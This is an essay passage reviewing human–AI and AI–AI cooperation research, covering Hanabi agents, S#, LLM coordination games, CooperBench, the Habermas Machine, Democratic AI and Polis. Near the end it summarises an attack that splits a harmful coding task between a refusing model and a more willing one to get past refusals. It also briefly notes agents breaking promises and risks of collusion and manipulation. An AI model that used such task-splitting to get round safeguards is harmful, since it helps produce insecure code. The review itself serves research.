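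To train other-play agents for Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours. They then asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew the game but weren't experts, to play once with an other-play agent and once with a leading self-play agent. In the table, the other-play agent's scores with AI partners are averages for agents of its type.

| | With its own copy | With separately trained agents of its type | With people |
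|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play agent** | 23.99 | 20.99 | 9.15 |
| **Other-play agent** | 24.06 | 22.07 | 15.75 |

People did better with the other-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on 3. Their games ended early in failure 85% of the time with the self-play agent and 45% of the time with the other-play agent. The other-play agent's average score with people, 15.75, was only slightly better than the score of about 15 that people had reached with an older agent, whose rules were written by hand to suit human players. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website. That average is only a rough basis for comparison, because online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach.

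Removing symmetries, as other-play does, doesn't remove every convention. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives an example in which two players choose levers twice and see each other's first choice. If they match in the first round, they could both repeat their choice or both switch. Either plan works perfectly if they share it, and other-play doesn't favor one over the other. Two agents trained separately with other-play can therefore match in the first round and fail in the second. People would presumably repeat the choice that had just worked, but that preference doesn't follow from the rules of the game.

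### Scores and preferences

People don't always prefer the partner they score best with. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, agents trained with a model that imitated a person and agents trained in an ordinary population of machines did about equally well with people, but people clearly preferred the first kind. Some participants complained of partners that got "stuck" until the participant moved out of the way.

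Siu, Peña and colleagues studied this more systematically in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025). They had Hanabi agents play 125 games with each possible partner, and measured how well the agents scored, how varied their actions were and how often they made plainly good or bad moves. Then 241 people played with and rated a selection of the agents, ranging from one that moved at random to some of the best available.

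In Hanabi, the team's final score only weakly predicted how much people liked an agent, even though players can't chat and have little else to judge a partner by. The variety of an agent's actions, its ability to work with unfamiliar AI partners and how often it made obviously sensible or foolish moves were all better predictors. A foolish move here means discarding a card that the player already knows is playable. Such a move may be part of a clever plan, but Siu and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid moves that merely look irrational to a person. They also describe other-play as a method that scores well among machines but gets poor ratings from people, so the higher scores that Hu and colleagues found may not mean that people would like playing with their agent.

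When people can refuse to work with a machine, their opinion of it matters as much as the team's score, and researchers have begun to measure that opinion separately. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems, using three studies with 409 participants. In one, 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

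### Partners with interests of their own

None of this would help Ruth much with Peter's agent, which may understand her well and still try to get more of the water. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues ran the main early experiment on that situation, reported in *Cooperating with machines* (2018). They wanted an algorithm that could build a lasting relationship with people or other machines in many different games where the two sides' interests partly conflict.

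"Cooperating with Machines" (2018) first compared 25 existing algorithms. The best overall performer, S++, cooperated readily with copies of itself, exploited weak opponents and limited its losses. With people, it reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. People did no better with each other, so the algorithm was not obviously the cause. Neither the people nor S++ could communicate with their partners.

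Crandall and colleagues therefore gave the algorithm a set of ready-made messages and called the result S#. Before play starts, S# works out a collection of strategies for the game, some fair and some bullying. It sets aside those that seem unlikely to earn its current target and prefers those that fit the plan its partner last proposed. It then picks one, sends messages that describe it and follows it for several rounds before adjusting the target based on what it earned. Because the messages come from the strategy in use, they usually indicate what S# will do. If Peter's agent worked this way, it could tell Ruth that it would ration as long as she did, and she could check next week whether it had.

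In three user studies, 220 people played 472 repeated games. The final study, with 66 people, covered the Prisoner's Dilemma and two other games. Letting players send messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Many players couldn't tell whether their partner was a machine.

That is still some of the best evidence for horizontal human–AI cooperation, but the conditions were favourable. The screen hid who the partner was, whereas Godazgar and colleagues later found that an "AI" label worsened the terms people offered. Players could also send only messages from a menu. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, a follow-up study, notes that when S# couldn't send messages, it cooperated at substantially higher rates with like-minded machines than with people.

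Meta's program Cicero, which played Diplomacy against people in 2022, belongs to the same line of work because Diplomacy is a mixed-motive game. The players could negotiate in ordinary language, which is much closer to how Ruth and Peter would argue about a well than choosing from fixed messages is.

### From trained players to language models

The agents in these experiments are now mostly of historical interest. Each could play only one game or one family of games, and Carroll and colleagues had to train a separate agent for every kitchen. People now work with general language models, which can start a game from a written description, without practice. Researchers still use the kitchens, however. In *CooT* (2025), a study of agents that adapt to a partner as they play, people cooked with seven different agents in each of three layouts.

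Language models are trained on text that describes many human habits, which Carroll and colleagues' self-play cooking agents never encountered in training. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that models prompted to choose each move did about as well as people in a game of hints and guesses, and used the same strategies. The models also occasionally made mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make.

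The same problem arose in other games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. She can switch a light on or leave it off for free, or pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. If they had agreed on a code, they could use the light to earn 10 every time. Without a code, Bob would be right half the time and they would average 0, so Alice should pay to remove the wall, which guarantees them 5.

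Leading models often used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro took "on" to mean cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each described its own choice as the usual or natural one. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, chose to remove the wall. Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. A private code could then have worked if a model's idea of "natural" were stable. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, but the models didn't settle on consistent codes, so the results got worse.

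Among more recent models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it much less often than GPT-5.2 had. A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions fixed the failure in the cat-and-dog game and reduced failures in about half of the nine games. It also made the models too cautious in games where partners could have developed a convention during play.

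Hayler and colleagues paired models only with models. A person in Bob's place might do better, because she could notice that the code was arbitrary, or worse, because she might trust a fluent machine. Other experiments have included both people and language models, but many put the person in charge. In the chip-trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the same model helped the group less as an adviser than as a delegate because of how people used its advice, which a test with only models could not have shown.

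### Do the two kinds of cooperation need the same abilities?

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *CooperBench*, theorising that human–AI cooperation and cooperation among AI agents rely on the same underlying abilities. If they are right, an agenda centred on AI–AI interaction would still produce machines that work well with people, and the 2025 report's emphasis would be much less of a problem.

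In their programming experiment, two agents start from the same software and each has to add a different feature. The features are compatible but affect overlapping parts of the code, so the agents need to agree on who changes what. They work in separate copies and can't see each other's changes, but they can send messages at any time. At the end, the experimenters merge the two sets of changes and test both features. The experiment includes 652 such tasks, drawn from 12 open-source libraries.

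Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that had to add both features. In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The models are from 2025, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

The agents used up to a fifth of their steps to send messages, which reduced clashes in which both agents edited the same lines. Such clashes occurred in 29.4% of cases when an agent opened with a plan, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But the messages did not significantly change the final success rate. In one case, the agents divided up the lines of code but never discussed which values their functions should use, so the merged program failed.

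Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures by hand to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but acted as if the partner's work wouldn't exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one its partner couldn't check. The remaining 26% were breakdowns in communication, such as unanswered questions. These causes correspond to the agenda's abilities of understanding, commitment and communication, all of which would also matter to a human colleague.

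The comparison with a single agent exaggerates the social part of the problem. The single agent can see all of the code and both features, whereas each member of a pair sees half and has to learn the rest from messages. Two human programmers might also struggle if they couldn't see each other's work. Khatua and colleagues contrast their agents with human teams, which usually gain from an extra member, but they base the claim about human teams on general experience, not on people doing these tasks.

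The older experiments offer mixed evidence on the theory. In favour of it, Strouse and colleagues found that the agent that did best with unfamiliar machines also did best with people, although it had never practised with a person. Siu and colleagues found that an agent's ability to play with unfamiliar AI partners gives some indication of whether people will like it. The ability to adapt to unfamiliar partners seems to be useful with both people and machines.

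The Hanabi scores of Hu and colleagues are the clearest evidence that testing agents only with other machines can fail to show how well they will play with people. The self-play and other-play agents were only about one point apart when they played with separately trained machines of their own type, but 6.6 points apart when they played with people. Similarly, S# without messages cooperated well with other S# agents but poorly with people. Perhaps a wider range of machine partners would have revealed the difference, but some requirements are particular to people, who tire, move slowly, prefer certain items, such as tomatoes, and take offence at moves that look stupid.

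People also change in response to the machine. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that developers train and test AI systems against a world that doesn't react, and that the results stop holding once people, institutions and other AI systems adapt. Joel Leibo, who worked on both the 2020 agenda and the 2025 report, co-wrote the paper. Its example is radiologists who grow used to an AI system's suggestions, lose some of their unaided skill, and then confirm the system's errors, which the system learns from in turn. Other AI agents may adapt in days, while people and institutions take weeks or years. The argument is theoretical and doesn't show how large the effect is, but it suggests that an hour of play with strangers is a poor test of a working relationship.

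A direct test of the theory would use the same tasks for every kind of pair. Experimenters could take agents that are about equally good alone and have each work with other agents and with people. If the same abilities matter, the agents that do best with machines should also do best with people. The rankings could still match for some other reason, so a stronger test would train some of the agents to cooperate better with machines, measure how much of the improvement carries over to people, and then try the reverse. Human pairs working under the same restrictions would show how much of the difficulty comes from not seeing the partner's work. The trials should last long enough for people to learn the agents' habits. At least one task should resemble the dispute over the well, because every pair in CooperBench shares a goal, and an agent that works very well with such a partner may still be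 ruthless when it negotiates.

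## 2020–2026: experiments on AI that helps people agree and make rules

Ruth and Peter might prefer to bargain with each other directly rather than through a machine. They could still use AI to find wording they both accept, design a fair quota, or learn what the other farmers in the valley think. Since the 2020 agenda, researchers have tested this kind of help on thousands of people, and much of the work came from DeepMind.

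### Drafting a statement that a group accepts

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) built a mediator from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. People in the UK, in groups of four or five, each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. The model used these opinions to draft 16 statements that the group might accept. A second model, trained on earlier participants' ratings, used each person's opinion to predict how strongly that person would agree with each draft. A formula combined the predictions into one score per draft, and the group saw the highest-scoring draft.

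The formula comes from welfare economics. If *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the predicted levels of agreement, the score is

*W* = [(1/*n*) Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−*α*)]^(1/(1−*α*))

where *α* sets how much the mediator dislikes inequality. At *α* = 0, the score is the plain average. As *α* grows, low levels of agreement count for more, and in the limit only the least satisfied person matters. At *α* = 1, where the formula breaks down, the geometric mean takes its place.

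Suppose a third farmer, Amina, joins the talks, and the mediator predicts agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Draft | Ruth | Peter | Amina | Average (*α* = 0) | Geometric mean (*α* = 1) | Lowest (*α* → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No pumping in August** | 7 | 7 | 1 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 1 |
| **Pump on alternate days** | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4 |

A mediator that maximises the average rating proposes the ban, which Amina can't accept. Under the other two settings, it proposes alternate days. In the experiments, however, the setting made no reliable difference to the average or lowest rating. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the drafts with the best average already took account of minority views.

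People agreed more with the chosen statements than with those of an ordinary prompted model in over 70% of comparisons. The selection step alone produced a smaller but statistically significant gain. When participants compared their favourite machine statement with their favourite opinion from another group member, they preferred the machine's 65% of the time. That comparison favours the machine, because the other members were stating their own views and weren't looking for a compromise.

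Another test checked whether the statements depended on the group's opinions. For some drafts, the experimenters secretly withheld one or two members' opinions from the model. Those members rated their agreement with the drafts 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale than the members whose opinions were included, though both rated the quality of the writing about the same. So the model was using members' opinions as well as writing agreeable prose.

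In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) added a comparison with human mediators. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The system differs from the earlier mediator in two ways. It turns each person's predicted scores into a ranking of the drafts and picks the winner by an election rule, so it doesn't need to assume that one person's 5 means the same as another's. It also shows the winning statement to the group, collects private criticisms and writes a revised version.

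A language model may write the same idea several times, so the election rule must handle near-duplicates. Suppose five of nine farmers prefer a statement in favour of quotas and four prefer one against. If the model writes two almost identical statements in favour, a count of first choices might give them three and two votes, and the statement against quotas would win with four. The Habermas Machine uses a rule that prevents duplicates from splitting the vote this way.

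To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, with training and a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and participants liked longer statements, but they still agreed more with the machine's after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions. The machine had a clearer advantage in speed, taking seconds while people took several minutes.

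The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the smaller camp's share from the larger one's, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. Across three rounds of data collection with 1,692 people, the average score rose by about eight points. In the first round, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people only read and rated each other's opinions, and their groups did not converge. Some part of the mediation therefore mattered, but it may not have been the AI, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence where the human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's.

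The statements represented minority opinions fairly well. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and an analysis of the wording found that their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statement and 36% in the revision. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29–32% of the rounds with a divided group, and the minority grew in 20–26%.

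Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly left out the expert testimony that such events usually include. The surveys came right before and after the discussions, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

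Participants also gave nothing up by endorsing a statement about prisons or the minimum wage, and the statements weren't binding. Ruth and Peter are in a harder position because both could sincerely endorse "We should ration in August" and still be tempted to draw freely. A good mediator might find them a fair plan, but they would need something like the valve to keep each other to it.

### Letting a machine design the rules

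The 2020 agenda suggested that people could choose an institution's aims and let an AI system search for rules that achieve them. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) tried this with taxes in a simulated economy. Simulated workers learn to do the best they can for themselves under the current taxes, while a planner learns which taxes produce the best results for society given how the workers respond. The workers and planner have to learn together because a high tax rate that would raise a lot if people kept working as before may raise little once they work less.

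In simple economies, the planner rediscovered the tax policy that economic theory recommends. In more complicated ones, it balanced equality and productivity better than standard tax systems, even though the workers learned to game the taxes. But the workers were programs, and real taxpayers may respond differently. A companion paper to *The AI Economist*, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), calls the work a proof of concept and does not endorse using the learned policies in practice.

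In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had people play a game for real money. In each round, four players received coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among them. One player always received 10 coins, and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins each.

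Imagine that the fund pays for work on the well. Ruth has 10 coins and puts in 5, while three poorer farmers have 2 coins each and put in both. The 11 coins grow to 17.6. Koster and colleagues used three standard rules for dividing such a fund, which would give these payouts:

| Rule | Basis for the payout | Ruth | Each poorer farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict egalitarian** | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
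| **Libertarian** | Coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| **Liberal egalitarian** | Share of one's own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. With equal shares, people get back only 0.4 coins for each coin they give, so they are tempted to give nothing. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 coins for each coin given, which rewards giving but leaves the rich far ahead. The liberal egalitarian rule rewards people for how much they give relative to what they have, but Ruth gets back only half of what she put in. In the experiments, the poorer players soon gave more under this rule, while the richer player's contributions stayed flat.

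To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust a rule to win as many of the simulated votes as possible. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use for the last four rounds. A rule that won three of the four votes had a 75% chance of being used.

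| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

The winning rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. When players' starting coins were most unequal, it did not reliably beat the liberal egalitarian rule, taking 47.4% of the vote. The human referees were 61 former players who had about an hour of training and earned £2 for each vote. They had far less practice than the AI, and they rewarded poorer players too little for contributing a large share of their coins.

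The rule trained on self-interested players failed when the starting coins were unequal. It paid mainly the three poorer players, presumably because they were the majority. The richer player then stopped contributing, and everyone lost. Strouse and colleagues had trained an agent to work with people in a kitchen game without any data from people. Here, such data clearly helped, except when all four players started with equal coins.

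A rule designed to win votes may treat a minority badly. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this but note that in their game, as in most real economies, the disadvantaged outnumber the rich. For other uses, they suggest building protections for minorities into the AI's objective, much as a constitution does. Without such protections, the rule could still harm a disadvantaged minority, such as ten smallholders in a valley with thirty large farms. They also stress that they are offering a research method, not an "AI government", and that elected officials should still put policies into effect.

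The game was easier than the well in one respect, because players received new coins every round. Selfish play in one round could not leave them without coins in the next, as overusing a well can leave people without water. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this research, considers how a planner might use incentives or penalties to protect a shared resource that replenishes at a fixed rate. It notes that people often develop their own norms for such resources, including irrigation water.

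### Changing who deals with whom

A planner can also change people's connections instead of the rules. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, put people into networks of 16. In each of 15 rounds, players could do nothing or cooperate, which cost them 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10. A cooperator with six cooperative neighbours therefore paid 0.30 and received 0.60, but doing nothing would have saved the 0.30. After each round, a planner suggested links to make or break, and the players could refuse.

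McKee and colleagues trained the planner by reinforcement learning in games with simulated people. They then compared it with three alternatives, using 768 participants in 48 groups. On average, 69.5% of players cooperated at the start.

| Planner | Cooperation in the final round |
|---|---|
| No changes to the network | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 57.0% |
| Keeps cooperators together and away from defectors | 61.2% |
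| Learned planner | 77.7% |

Earlier researchers had mostly tried to isolate people who didn't cooperate. The learned planner broke links between defectors, but early in the game it often connected them to cooperators, so they ended up in small, very cooperative neighbourhoods. More people cooperated, even though defectors still did at least as well as cooperators on average. The planner stayed in place until the end, so the experiment can't show whether people would have kept cooperating without it. The method is also better suited to situations where people can change partners, such as a social network that suggests new contacts, than to those where they can't, such as two people sharing a well.

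Much simpler programs can have similar effects. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), Shirado and Christakis ran an experiment with 1,024 people, using bots that knew only what was happening nearby and intervened in people's choice of partners. Cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% over the game. The games differed, so the figures don't show which planner was better, but they suggest that deep learning may not be essential.

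Shirado and Christakis had already found that bots could help people who shared a common interest. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017), they asked networks of 20 to solve a puzzle in which everyone had to choose a different colour from their neighbours. Some networks included three bots, which usually chose the colour that caused the fewest clashes with their neighbours but sometimes picked one at random.

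Random choices help because sensible people can get stuck. Suppose four players in a row choose green, orange, orange and green. The middle two clash, but neither has a reason to switch, because they would then clash with the player on their other side. If the third player switches to green anyway, the fourth can remove the new clash by choosing orange.

The best bots occupied central positions and chose randomly 10% of the time. They cut the median time to a solution from 232 seconds to 103. According to Northwestern University's *Bad bots do good*, groups with these bots also solved the puzzle in 85% of games, against 67% for people alone, while groups whose bots chose randomly 0% or 30% of the time did no better than people alone. The experiment's supplementary information lists 20 sessions for each arrangement of bots and 30 for people alone, so the success rates amount to 17 of 20 and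 20 of 30, which is weaker evidence than the gain in speed.

### Gathering thousands of opinions

The mediators worked with groups of about five, but the irrigation board may want to hear from the whole valley. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, cites the political scientist James Fishkin's argument that it is hard to include many people, treat them equally and have them think an issue through, all at the same time. For example, a referendum involves little deliberation, while a citizens' assembly leaves out most of the public.

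Polis, which the 2020 agenda mentioned, lets many people take part but limits discussion among them. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The software puts the votes in a large table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) explains that it then draws a map of opinion using singular value decomposition, a way of finding the few patterns that account for most of the variation. People who vote alike appear close together, and the software can group them and show where the groups agree.

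Grouping matters because a simple count can hide a division. Suppose 30 farmers live upstream and 10 live downstream.

| Statement | Upstream | Downstream | All 40 farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Upstream farms should pump first** | 30 agree | 0 agree | 75% |
| **The board should repair the leaking main** | 21 agree | 7 agree | 70% |

A poll would rank the proposal to give upstream farms priority first. A map of the votes would show that this proposal divides the valley and that both groups support the repair. The software doesn't need data on where people live, because the split appears in how they vote.

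Public bodies already use Polis. Austria's citizens' climate council ran a conversation on it for the wider public. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, reports that two Dutch ministries, three provinces and their partners have been developing a Dutch version since 2023, with several pilots running. The study examines how the developer, the organiser and the participants each shaped the conversations, and therefore the resulting maps.

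Votes on short statements leave out most of people's reasons. In 2023, Small and colleagues therefore looked at what language models could add to Polis, including summaries of what participants write. A summary is easier to read than hundreds of statements, but a model may misstate or leave out what somebody said, a problem that a table of votes largely avoids.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) takes a more formal approach. Traditional voting theory assumes a fixed list of options, but a language model can write new ones and estimate how much each person would support them. The method aims for a set of statements that represents the population proportionally, instead of one statement that everybody accepts. For example, if four statements are to represent forty farmers, any ten who think alike have a good claim to one of them. This keeps disagreement visible and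 spares each group from accepting watered-down wording, but the farmers' board still has to decide what to do about the disagreement.

The Habermas Machine might also handle larger groups if it worked in stages. The Knight Institute essay describes a hypothetical 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then across each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statement at every stage, which would be hard if a model processed 1,000 opinions at once.

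Deciding in stages could let a minority view win. If six people in ten were enough to carry each of three stages, a view could win with 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 supporters out of 1,000. The Habermas Machine doesn't decide by majority in this way, and its revised statements gave minorities extra weight, so the distortion would probably be smaller. But Tessler and colleagues tested groups of up to five, and the essay warns that a machine seeking approval from many people may produce short, bland statements.

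### Legitimacy, sameness and the developer

Some people object in principle to a computer writing political statements, even good ones. Defenders reply that the machine only makes proposals, which people can criticise, change or reject. The Knight Institute essay also suggests showing participants how the system predicted their preferences, so that they can correct it. This is a reasonable answer as long as the results aren't binding. Once a board has to act on the statement, a farmer who dislikes it will want to know why the system chose it, and the model's predictions are much harder to explain than a show of hands.

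*Computation and Deliberation*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, raises a related concern about the Habermas Machine. It argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democracy, but the machine's participants never meet, so they have no chance to build trust. The essay also notes that people may speak more freely in private mediation because other participants can't judge them. Nobody yet knows how much trust matters for carrying out an agreement, according to the essay. Trust may matter more than the agreement's wording for Ruth and Peter, who will share the well for years.

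A second worry is that AI mediation will make people's opinions more alike. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every view in it. They also checked whether slanted statements from the machine had influenced people's opinions. In the citizens' assembly, opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions, but groups that saw more statements leaning one way did not move significantly further that way.

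That check is reassuring but limited. The estimated effect was positive, and a test with about 125 observations could have missed a modest influence. It also measured only how far statements leaned for or against a proposal. A mediator could influence people in other ways, such as repeatedly leaving out one kind of argument. A small bias would matter more if one system mediated for a whole country.

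The system also depends on whoever builds it. The developer chooses the training data, and a model may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to express their views. Defenders point out that people can inspect the election rule and that a community could change it to give minorities more weight. Tessler and colleagues have also released their questions and data. But inaccurate predictions can still lead to an unfair result, even if the votes are counted fairly.

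Communities could reduce their dependence by building a mediator from any general chatbot. In 2024 this meant a weaker mediator, because the specially trained Chinchilla system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had only been given instructions. Models have improved a great deal since, so the gap may have closed. Somebody would still have to run the system and protect people's private opinions, and the essay leaves open who should do it. It also leaves open whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes are real, or would misstate their views to influence the result.

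### Sending an AI representative

The Habermas Machine chooses a draft by holding an election in which a model fills in every participant's ballot. The participants see only the winner or a few leading drafts. A model could also write a person's opinions and criticisms, as Jarrett, Pislar and colleagues, including Bakker and Tessler, proposed in *Language agents as digital representatives in collective decision-making* (2023). Such representatives could take part in far more discussions than the people they represent have time for.

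The representatives' accuracy would matter more than a mediator's, because the people they represent may never see the result. It also matters whose votes they get wrong, not just how many. Suppose 22 of the forty farmers want quotas and 18 don't, and the representatives get 10% of the votes wrong. If the errors are spread evenly across both sides, the expected count is 21.6 to 18.4, and quotas still win on average. If all four errors fall on supporters of quotas, perhaps smallholders who wrote very little, quotas lose by 18 to 22.

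Predicting a vote is also easier than predicting a discussion. Ruth may oppose quotas on Monday and accept them on Tuesday after Peter shows her that his trees are dying. A model of her opinions on Monday would have to predict whether this would change her mind. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) treats interaction as a challenge alongside representation. In trials of the Habermas Machine, participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in about 30% of rounds, which gives some idea of the difficulty.

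Ruth could limit the risk by using her representative only to follow the discussion and approving any quota herself, so that she would still be a party to the agreement. If the representative could also accept a quota for her, the valley would be in the situation the 2020 agenda shows in panel D, where agents cooperate on their principals' behalf. It would then be exposed to the failures between AI agents that the 2025 report describes.

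## February 2025: where people appear in the multi-agent risk report

In the 2025 report, people mostly own AI agents or suffer when the agents fail. They seldom deal with an agent themselves, and when they do, they are usually supervising it or being threatened or tricked by it. Hammond and colleagues never describe an ordinary negotiation between a person and someone else's agent, such as Ruth's negotiation with Peter's agent.

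### Ten headings and their limits

The report's three failure modes are miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Its seven risk factors can contribute to any of these, and several may do so at once. Suppose Ruth's agent hides how much water she has stored. Peter's agent suspects this and pumps more, hers does the same, and within hours the well is dry. Promising to pump less wouldn't have helped, because neither agent would have believed the other. Private information, a feedback loop and a lack of trust all contributed to this conflict.

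Hammond and colleagues focus on specific ways in which harm could come about. They "almost entirely neglect" upsides such as wider access to AI, a more even spread of its benefits, and help with cooperating.

The report also leaves out any risk that could arise "in essentially the same way" with a single AI system. This excludes alignment, which the 2020 agenda had also left largely to others. The report concentrates on advanced AI because greater autonomy and power make the effects worse, although some of its examples involve fairly simple pricing and trading programs. It takes a mainly technical viewpoint, partly because of its writers' expertise and partly to keep the task manageable.

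None of these rules mentions people. Hammond and colleagues narrowed the subject of their report, but they still describe cooperative AI as a field that deals with cooperation problems "between humans, AI agents, or combinations thereof".

### Counting the people

The 2025 report has 13 case studies, and one of its tables lists 33 instances (ways in which a risk can arise) and 40 research directions. The count below includes an entry only if its main text describes a person who deals with an AI system and makes a choice that could change the outcome, such as trusting the system, taking its advice, overriding it or giving in to it. People who only own, build or regulate a system, or who only suffer harm, don't count. Neither do footnotes or passing references to other research.

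By this rule, people take an active part in 2 of the 13 case studies, 5 of the 33 instances and 4 of the 40 directions.

| Heading | What goes wrong | Instances with an active person | Directions with an active person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Miscoordination** | Agents with the same goal fail to work together | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| **Conflict** | Agents with different goals miss out on mutual gains | 2 of 3 | 1 of 6 |
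| **Collusion** | Agents cooperate when they shouldn't | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| **Information asymmetries** | Some agents know things that others don't | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| **Network effects** | Errors or changes spread among connected agents | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| **Selection pressures** | Training or competition rewards bad behaviour | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| **Destabilising dynamics** | Agents' reactions to each other get out of control | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
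| **Commitment and trust** | Agents can't make believable promises, or make dangerous ones | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| **Emergent agency** | A group develops abilities or goals that no member has | 0 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| **Multi-agent security** | Attackers use groups of agents or target them | 1 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| **Total** | | 5 of 33 | 4 of 40 |

The five instances involve commanders who take advice from AI, people who face AI-assisted blackmail, people deciding whether to trust unfamiliar software agents, operators who may need to stop an automated system, and targets of mass manipulation. Two of the directions call for human oversight of high-stakes decisions. The other two propose tests, including tests of whether groups of agents can manipulate people.

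One of the two case studies concerns the operators of a missile defence system. In the other, an attacker splits a harmful task between two language models, a very capable one that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that is more willing. Each model alone produced code with a security hole less than 3% of the time when asked, but the attacker succeeded 43% of the time by giving each model the part it would do. The attacker has an active role, but this is hardly cooperation in the sense used in this field.

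The case of German petrol stations, which began to use pricing algorithms in 2017, is more typical. Profit margins then rose by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across markets with any competition. Drivers paid more, but the case includes nothing they did in response. In another case, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. At first it could answer about 96% of factual questions from the text, but by the eighth rewrite fewer than 60%. The experiment had no human readers, who might have noticed when a story stopped making sense.

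Other readers could reasonably classify some entries differently. The entry on feedback loops mentions human overseers who are too slow to react, and the one on changing networks covers the risk that AI systems may prefer to deal with each other instead of with people. A proposal for monitoring networks includes recording how often people and AI systems interact. Adding every borderline entry would raise the totals to about 10 of 33 instances and 7 of 40 directions, still a minority of each.

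The count may also understate how far the ideas apply to people. Hammond and colleagues often use "agent" in the broad sense of game theory, and they explain private information with the example of a car buyer who can't trust the seller. The same theory would cover Ruth and Peter's agent. But they say AI systems differ enough from people and companies to create different risks, and they go on to describe those risks.

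### Promises and overrides

"Commitment and trust" is the only one of the ten headings whose summary mentions human–AI interactions. Hammond and colleagues note there that a lack of trust can prevent people and AI systems from achieving mutual gains. The 2020 agenda left out promises between people and machines, so on this topic the 2025 report includes slightly more about people.

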